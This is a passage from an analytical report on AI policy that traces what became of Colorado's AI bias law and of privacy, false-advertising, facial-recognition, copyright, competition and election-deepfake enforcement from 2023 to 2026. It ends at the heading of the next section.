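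The act never took effect. Polis had signed it "with reservations" and asked legislators to amend it, the Denver radio station KYGO reported. In August 2025 he called a special session, in which legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. He also set up a working group, which delivered a draft replacement in March 2026, according to StateScoop.

Federal opposition grew in the meantime. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, arguing that the act would violate its freedom of speech by making it alter its chatbot, Grok, to suit Colorado's views on fairness. It also argued that the act regulated business outside the state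 and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague.

On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on equal-protection grounds. It objected that the act would force companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and that the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination, which the department saw as permission to discriminate. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, whom xAI had sued, joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case while legislators reconsidered the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

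Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and had passed it by 12 May. The Senate approved it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both bills. The new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, as CFO Dive noted, but keeps many of the individual rights.

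| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Technology whose output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Reporting and records | Developers report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Developers give deployers technical documentation; both keep records for three years |
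| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person | The same, with the explanation due within 30 days |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation where possible, until 2030 |

Older discrimination laws still apply to these systems. For lawsuits under those laws, the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers, and it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A software supplier therefore can't use its contracts to shift all of that risk onto employers.

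The attorney general must adopt rules on parts of the act before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Much of the argument has been about when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, officials would presume that it did if the output concerned the person being decided on, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome matched it. Without a presumption of this kind, a company could escape the law by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends.

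Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it would also cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind the office later. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

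The FTC, meanwhile, had turned against laws like Colorado's original act. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which AI companies may be deceiving customers if they steer their products towards undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as an example of a law that appears to coerce companies into such steering, and said federal law would override such a law where the two conflict. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, obeying the act would be no defence to a deception charge. In 2023 the FTC had brought a case against Rite Aid partly because the company's software made more errors in some neighbourhoods than in others. The 2026 statement would use the same section of the same statute to treat some corrections for unequal results as possible violations.

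Colorado had already repealed the provision that the FTC objected to, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the plan would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that the agency had no power to displace state laws that Congress had left in place. Noah Kenney, an AI consultant who also sent comments, told Stateline that the effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". That seems right for a proposed policy statement, though pressure alone may affect whether companies test their models for bias.

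### Where the concern survived

The most important American case is a private lawsuit against the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023, saying that employers using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him in April 2024. That July, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025, less than a month after Trump's order, the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. The order could not affect the case, because workers can sue under the statutes without the agencies' help. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications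 in the period at issue, and it denies that its tools discriminate.

State officials have also used the theory. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, partly over a scoring model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. She alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested for it. Earnest denied wrongdoing. No federal agency brought a public case of this kind over a lender's model in the 21 months after the pledge.

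A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, or from using postcodes as a stand-in for race. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of pass rates by sex and race, the comparison made in the hiring example. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on AI bias in 2025. The bill's sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, later suggested that states might aim for transparency and disclosure instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*.

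California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new act. They cover fewer systems, only those that substantially replace human judgment, but give people broader rights to opt out or appeal. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools that only assess a job applicant's ability to perform. An employer can refuse an opt-out from such a tool if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California's privacy regulation thus addresses algorithmic discrimination here as a condition of an exemption.

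The EU still treats algorithmic discrimination as a concern but has delayed its rules on it. The AI Act's duties for its listed high-risk uses, including the duty to check data for bias, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force six days before the first deadline postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards for complying were not ready. European law has banned indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, by race and in employment since 2000, so victims can already sue, but without the records that the Act will require companies to keep.

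### Election, compliance cost or framing?

The election explains nearly all of the federal reversal. The EEOC withdrew its guidance within days of the change of president, although Congress had not amended the statutes, and most of the later steps carried out a presidential order. The number of cases the reversal prevented is less clear. A Democratic administration would perhaps have kept the guidance and, at the earlier pace, brought a handful more cases by the end of 2026. The loss of the credit rule and the statisticians will probably last longer, since a new administration would need years to replace either.

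In Colorado, compliance cost mattered more than federal pressure. Democrats held the governor's office, the attorney general's office and both chambers throughout. Governor Polis expressed doubts about the state's AI act six months before the 2024 election, legislators delayed it four months before Trump's order named it, and the working group finished its draft before xAI sued. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) attributes the act's replacement to several years of negotiation, in which technology companies warned that the original duties would drive firms out of the state. Federal pressure may have affected the timing, because legislators introduced the replacement bill only a week after the Justice Department moved to join the suit, but the legislative session was also about to end.

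The European delay supports this reading. EU governments did not object to the idea of indirect discrimination, yet they gave companies another 16 months to prepare for the listed uses.

How officials described the problem affected what Colorado kept more than whether it retreated. The 2024 act treated unequal results between groups as the harm and required companies to look for them. The 2026 act treats the harm as an unexplained or mistaken decision about one person, who can ask for reasons and a human reviewer. Companies can comply without comparing groups, so the Justice Department's objection to preventing disparate impact applies much less to the new act, and 91 of the 98 legislators who voted on final passage in the two chambers supported it. The drawback is that a woman rejected by the software in the hiring example would not learn that it passes 50% of men and 30% of women, although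 she could learn how it had scored her and have someone review the decision.

The new wording may not end the lawsuit either. The magistrate judge's order (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act, and xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction.

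## Which early priorities were pursued under laws that already existed?

The four US agencies that signed the April 2023 joint statement argued that existing law already covered AI. Applying those laws to discrimination achieved little, but cases involving privacy, deceptive claims about AI and copyright have all produced orders, payments or court rulings under statutes older than ChatGPT, though some of those results did not last. Concerns that officials raised in 2023 about competition and about brokers' use of prediction software led to very little.

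### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In mid-2023, the G7 governments ranked privacy third among the risks of generative AI. By then Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 2018. The GDPR requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal basis for doing so and to tell people about it.

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data until further notice, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy (European Audiovisual Observatory). In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met its demands by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave users a way to keep their data out of training and added an age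 check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical about European enforcement, attributes these changes to the regulator.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for an inadequate privacy policy, weak age checks, failing to notify the regulator of the March 2023 breach, and failing to run an information campaign the regulator had ordered in April 2023. It told OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

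On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier and did not decide it until November.

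The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already reached a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing violations, and that it had sent those to Ireland and kept the finished ones. It relied on a passage describing the opinion's questions as concerning "mainly" continuing violations, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that "mainly" does not mean "only". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains the court's other reason, which was that if the type of violation decided which regulator had power, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who could bring the case.

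Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take them up, so that the file only "changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland cannot, no regulator can now punish what OpenAI did at launch, and any company in the same position could escape a pending fine by opening a European office. The paper has the stronger argument on the finished violations, because the court never explained where Ireland's power over them would come from. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question if a national court refers it.

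The ruling concerned only the 2024 decision, so the Garante's emergency order survived. The Italian authority therefore got its quickest results from the order, which required the least proof, and lost the decision it had spent twenty months preparing.

### European privacy enforcement since then

In spring 2023 regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened inquiries into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce published only preliminary views, in May 2024. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. GDPR cases rarely end in fines. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 did.

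Regulators can still act against companies without an EU base. In January 2025 the Garante barred DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose owners had not engaged with the regulator's questions. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for weak protection of minors and a late risk assessment, according to Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news-agency report. The company had also been slow to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of firms based outside the EU.

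Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has mostly preferred negotiation. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some identifying details removed. The DPC did go to court in August 2024, asking the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The companies have promised not to, but the DPC did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep the promise.

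The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and says it is valuable because officials can influence a product before launch. That is an advantage, since a fine three years after launch does nothing for the people whose data has already been used to train a model. But a private agreement sets no precedent, and the report is the regulator's own account of its success.

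In December 2024 the EDPB advised that, under the GDPR, a developer may train a model on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interest" if it passes a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The board added that using personal data unlawfully in training could make it unlawful to deploy the resulting model, unless the developer has properly anonymised that model. This would give the rule some force, because a company can absorb a fine more easily than withdraw a model.

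The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued in July, cover the automated copying of websites. They suggest that developers define what data they need before collecting it, filter out sensitive categories and consider synthetic data. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) highlights the advice to leave out sites that object, for instance through a file telling automated programs to keep away. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. By contrast, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR to make clearer that AI training can count as a legitimate interest.

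Canadian privacy regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent. Their investigation began in spring 2023 and took about three years. They agreed with much of what Italy's Garante had alleged within four months of ChatGPT's release.

### Facial recognition

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police. By October 2025 it claimed to hold more than 60 billion images. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). They made most of these decisions in 2022, before the European lists were complete.

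Clearview has no European office, and fines against it are difficult to collect. Italy's €20 million fine of 2022 was still unpaid in 2025, and Italians' photographs were still on the company's servers despite an order to delete them (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*). In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, hoping to make the executives personally liable.

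The United Kingdom's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. At a hearing that opened on 19 October 2026, the Court of Appeal considered whether British privacy law applies to a foreign company working for foreign police forces (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). One of the campaign groups that joined the case, Privacy International, argued that only governments can claim state immunity, not their contractors.

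In the United States, people whose faces Clearview had collected sued under state laws, including Illinois's 2008 act on biometric data. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered them a 23% stake in the company, which University of Miami Law Review's *Take It at Face Value* values at about $51.75 million. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the approval of that settlement. The judges found procedural faults but did not object in principle to paying people in shares, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

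Texas pursued facial recognition under a state law from 2009. Its attorney general sued Meta in February 2022 for using the technology on Facebook photographs without consent, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

Older privacy law can also restrict the police. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The country's regulator ruled the search unlawful (epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*). The EU has gone beyond the GDPR by banning Clearview's method, the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. The European Parliament proposed the ban in 2023, and it has applied under the AI Act since February 2025.

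### False claims about AI

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the decision to buy. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. These rules don't depend on how a product works, so the FTC could apply them to AI without writing new ones.

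FTC staff warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI in February 2023. That August the agency sued the sellers of Automators, who had promised that AI would help run profitable online stores, alleging that customers had lost $22 million. On 25 September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases, and it brought more such cases after the change of president.

| Company and date | What the FTC alleged | Money |
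|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human one | $193,000 payment |
| Ascend Ecom, September 2024 | It promised large earnings from online stores run with AI | At least $25 million in alleged losses |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders, September 2024 | It sold training and ready-made "AI-powered" stores that rarely earned what it promised | Customers paid up to tens of thousands of dollars each |
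| FBA Machine, sued June 2024, part of the September announcement | It guaranteed income from AI-assisted stores | $15.9 million in alleged losses |
| Rytr, September 2024 | Its writing tool produced false customer reviews | None |
| Evolv, November 2024 | It claimed that its AI scanners reliably told weapons from harmless objects | None, but some schools could cancel contracts |
| accessiBe, January 2025 | It claimed that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million payment |
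| Click Profit, March 2025 | It sold supposedly AI-driven online stores as passive income | At least $14 million in alleged losses |
| Workado, April 2025 | It advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests showed 53% | None |
| Air AI, August 2025 | It claimed that its software could replace sales staff, and refused promised refunds | Up to $250,000 lost by individual buyers |

Most of the money in the table is alleged losses, and the FTC recovers only part of such losses because defendants have often spent the money. The large cases have little to do with advanced technology. They involve "passive income" schemes, which the FTC had pursued for decades, with AI as the latest selling point.

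The Rytr case was different because the FTC accused the company of giving its customers a way to deceive others, not of lying to them. Its writing assistant could generate testimonials, and the agency alleged that it added details users had never supplied, producing text they could post as genuine reviews. A few subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republican dissenters, warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle" merely because a customer might misuse it. The final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any review generator.

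Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements. Under Ferguson, the agency had already finalized the DoNotPay order and continued the other Operation AI Comply cases. Republican and Democratic commissioners had approved all of those cases unanimously.

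The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, also used existing law against misleading claims about AI. In December 2023 its chair, Gary Gensler, warned companies against "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 respectively. Delphia had falsely told clients that its models learned from their personal data, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that relied heavily on human workers, but it imposed no fine.

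The largest of these cases came under President Trump's appointees. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contractors in the Philippines did most of the work by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero. Two months earlier the SEC had created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies and put fraud involving AI first on the unit's list of priorities.

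The concern about deceptive AI claims outlived the change of government mainly because neither party defends the conduct. Republican commissioners who thought AI was over-regulated could still pursue people who lied about it, and could argue that doing so protected honest developers. The victims had also lost measurable amounts of money. Deception cases do not require agreement about what a fair model would be, the question over which the discrimination cases broke down.

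The present leadership has also given section 5 a new target, in its July 2026 proposal on ideological steering by AI companies.

### Copyright

Authors and programmers sued AI companies over copyright before it appeared on any regulator's list in the period. In November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant trained on their work. Artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023. Any copyright owner can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

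In the United States, most of these copyright cases depend on "fair use", a defence that lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In February 2025 a court in Delaware rejected the defence and found that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its legal summaries to build a competing research tool. But Ross's system was not generative, so the ruling did not settle the cases about chatbots.

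Two judges in the same California court ruled on the use of copyrighted books to train AI in June 2025, two days apart. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, and compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching children to write would produce more competing books. Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a child cannot flood the market with millions of rival works. He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors suing it offered almost no evidence of such flooding. He thought authors with better evidence would often win.

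Both judges ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed about the market factor, which could decide many later cases. Publishers can try to prove lost sales if indirect competition counts, but if only copying of a particular book counts, they will usually fail unless a model reproduces passages from it.

The largest payment came from a narrower issue. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that keeping them was not fair use even if training was. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works, and he gave preliminary approval in September 2025. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. That range explains why Anthropic settled even though it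 had just won on training. The agreement covered past conduct and gave no licence for future training.

Several music companies also settled with the song generators Udio and Suno in late 2025 for undisclosed sums. In Britain, Getty Images largely lost its case against Stability AI in November 2025, when the High Court held that an image model is not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty received permission to appeal.

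Legislators have done less. After abandoning its planned text-mining exception in February 2023, the British government tried to broker a voluntary code, but gave up a year later when the two sides could not agree. In December 2024 a new government proposed letting developers mine protected work unless the owner opted out. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded, and only 3% of those who answered the online survey supported that option. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the Commons removed the requirement each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, only required ministers to report on the subject. They no longer had a preferred option when they reported in March 2026.

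Members of the US Congress have introduced bills on disclosure and consent, but Congress has left the central question to the courts. The EU passed a law that, since August 2025, has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. These requirements are close to what the European Parliament asked for in 2023. The underlying right already existed under a 2019 directive, which lets copyright owners in the EU opt out of commercial text mining.

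### Two concerns that produced little

The Commons committee worried in 2023 that a few companies controlled most of the data and computing power. Competition authorities shared the concern. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of AI models in May 2023, and in January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships.

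The FTC inquiry ended in January 2025 with a staff report that described how investors gained influence over AI developers and how developers committed to spend much of the money invested on their investors' cloud services. The report did not recommend bringing a case. The CMA examined several partnerships and blocked none. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers, because Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not since gained control. The partnerships were harder to challenge than ordinary takeovers because the investors had bought access and influence without buying the companies.

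Competition cases involving AI have since shifted from who owns a stake in AI developers to how established platforms treat competitors. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's search case against Google barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini app. That December the European Commission opened investigations into Google's use of publishers' content for AI and Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp.

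The other concern did not lead to a final rule. In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software to guide customers' behaviour, for instance by prompting them to trade more often. Firms would have had to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any conflict of interest that put their profits ahead of the customer's. Industry groups objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets, and that disclosing a conflict, the usual remedy, would no longer be enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

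### How long each concern took

| Concern | First official warning or trigger | First formal action | Delay | Law used | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy in ChatGPT | Bug, March 2023 | Italian order, March 2023 | 10 days | GDPR, 2016 | Persisted; fine annulled |
| False AI claims (FTC) | Staff warning, February 2023 | Automators suit, August 2023 | 6 months | FTC Act, 1914 | Persisted |
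| False AI claims (SEC) | Chair's warning, December 2023 | Two settlements, March 2024 | 3 months | Advisers Act, 1940 | Persisted |
| Copyright | Lists from June 2023 | Private suit, November 2022 | Suit came first | Copyright Act, 1976 | Persisted, mainly in court |
| Competition in AI | CMA review, May 2023 | No case against the partnerships | – | Merger and antitrust law | Changed form |
| Predictive software in finance | SEC proposal, July 2023 | None | – | New rule needed | Lapsed |
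| Bias in high-risk uses (EU) | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | Duties due December 2027 | 80 months | AI Act, 2024 | Persisted; delayed |

The delays depend on the starting date. The Italian order came four months after ChatGPT's release, and Operation AI Comply came nineteen months after the FTC's first warning. But the gap in delays between the old statutes and the AI Act is too large for the choice of date to explain.

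Having a law in place did not always lead to enforcement, as competition policy shows. American antitrust law dates from 1890, and the authorities used their power to demand documents, but no case against the partnerships followed. Discrimination law was also decades old, and the agencies' pledge to use it led to few cases. The privacy and deception cases moved faster, partly because officials could object to something specific, such as a bug or an advertisement, while concerns about the partnerships rested mainly on a prediction about future market power.

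The evidence is weaker for the claim that old statutes make action harder to undo. The Rytr order was based on a law more than a century old and lasted a year. The CFPB removed its ban on unequal effects in lending without any change to the 1974 credit act. In both cases, new officials read the same statute differently. A court overturned the Italian fine by applying a jurisdiction rule from the regulation the Garante was enforcing.

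A better way to predict whether an action will last is to look at who supported it and who else could bring it. The Rytr case drew the only split vote in Operation AI Comply, and it was the only one of those cases that the new leadership reversed. That is a small sample, but a forecaster could have seen the dissent in September 2024, before the election. Copyright holders can sue without official support, so a change of administration could not have ended the authors' claims against Anthropic. Those claims led to a larger payment than the FTC and the SEC have obtained in all their cases over false AI claims combined.

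## What became of disinformation, and where did laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots come from?

Disinformation topped the G7 governments' ranking of generative AI risks in 2023, and many legislatures responded with laws. But in the United States, courts have struck down some of the strictest ones, and the federal government has stopped much of its work on disinformation. The rules that remain there and in Europe mostly require labels. Sexual deepfakes had no heading of their own on any of the fourteen lists, and companion chatbots did not appear at all. Binding laws now cover both, probably because the public can name people whom deepfakes or chatbots have hurt.

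### An old law for cloned voices

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act already required callers to get consent before making most robocalls.

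The FCC acted within three weeks because it already had a statute it could apply and had opened an inquiry into AI robocalls the previous November. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about the technology, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The ruling applies whether or not a call's content is true. A campaign can still use a cloned voice if the recipient consents, and the ruling does not cover video or social media.

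### Election deepfakes in court

By December 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). Most of these laws either forbid deceptive material or require a disclaimer. Minnesota's 2023 law is among the toughest. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election, knowing it is fake and intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

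California passed two laws in September 2024. AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. AB 2655 would have made social media platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan", sued, and the satirical site Babylon Bee later joined the litigation. Federal judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 within weeks, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024).

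In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court, E.D. California, struck down AB 2839 entirely. Under the First Amendment, a state that restricts speech because of its subject must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means, a demanding test called strict scrutiny. Judge Mendez held that AB 2839 had to pass this test because it singled out speech about elections. It also favored some viewpoints, since it covered fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Candidates could post altered videos of themselves with a disclaimer, while ordinary users faced a ban. The judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason but found that the state could have used narrower means.

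California had argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud law, which the First Amendment permits. The judge replied that the law covered content "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury. A legislature could meet this objection by requiring proof of injury, but then the law could be enforced only after the injury, too late to protect the election.

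By then, a judge had already struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was among the challengers. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers.

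Hawaii lost a similar case on 30 January 2026. Its law banned recklessly distributing deceptive media when doing so might damage a candidate's reputation or prospects (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The judge found that the law "discriminates based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Minnesota's law has survived so far, though no appeals court has upheld it on the merits. Mary Franson, a Republican legislator, asked for an injunction 16 months after the law passed, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court refused because she had waited too long. In a separate case, a judge rejected X's Section 230 argument but did not rule on its free-speech claim.

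Disclosure rules have fared better. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that California kept a rule requiring candidates and political committees to say when they use AI to create or substantially alter an advertisement.

### Labels and the censorship dispute

The EU and China both chose to require labels. Under the EU's AI Act, people who publish deepfakes have had to disclose them since August 2026, and developers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A company that ignores the marking duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

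Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, and platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. A label shows how an image was made, not whether its message is true, so these duties address only part of what the G7 governments feared. The governments' joint response was modest, as their ministers only planned projects with the OECD and UNESCO to "explore measures and practices to counter disinformation".

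Disinformation also became a partisan issue in the United States. Many Republicans concluded that official work against it was a way to censor conservatives, citing officials' contacts with social media companies over the pandemic and the 2020 election. Supporters of the work replied that platforms had been free to ignore the officials. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit on this question because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries.

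President Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day back in office. Within weeks his administration suspended staff who worked on election misinformation at the federal cybersecurity agency and closed the FBI's foreign-influence task force. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the agency's AI risk framework, one of the fourteen lists. Federal officials were now opposing a concern that their predecessors had listed.

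### From schools to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

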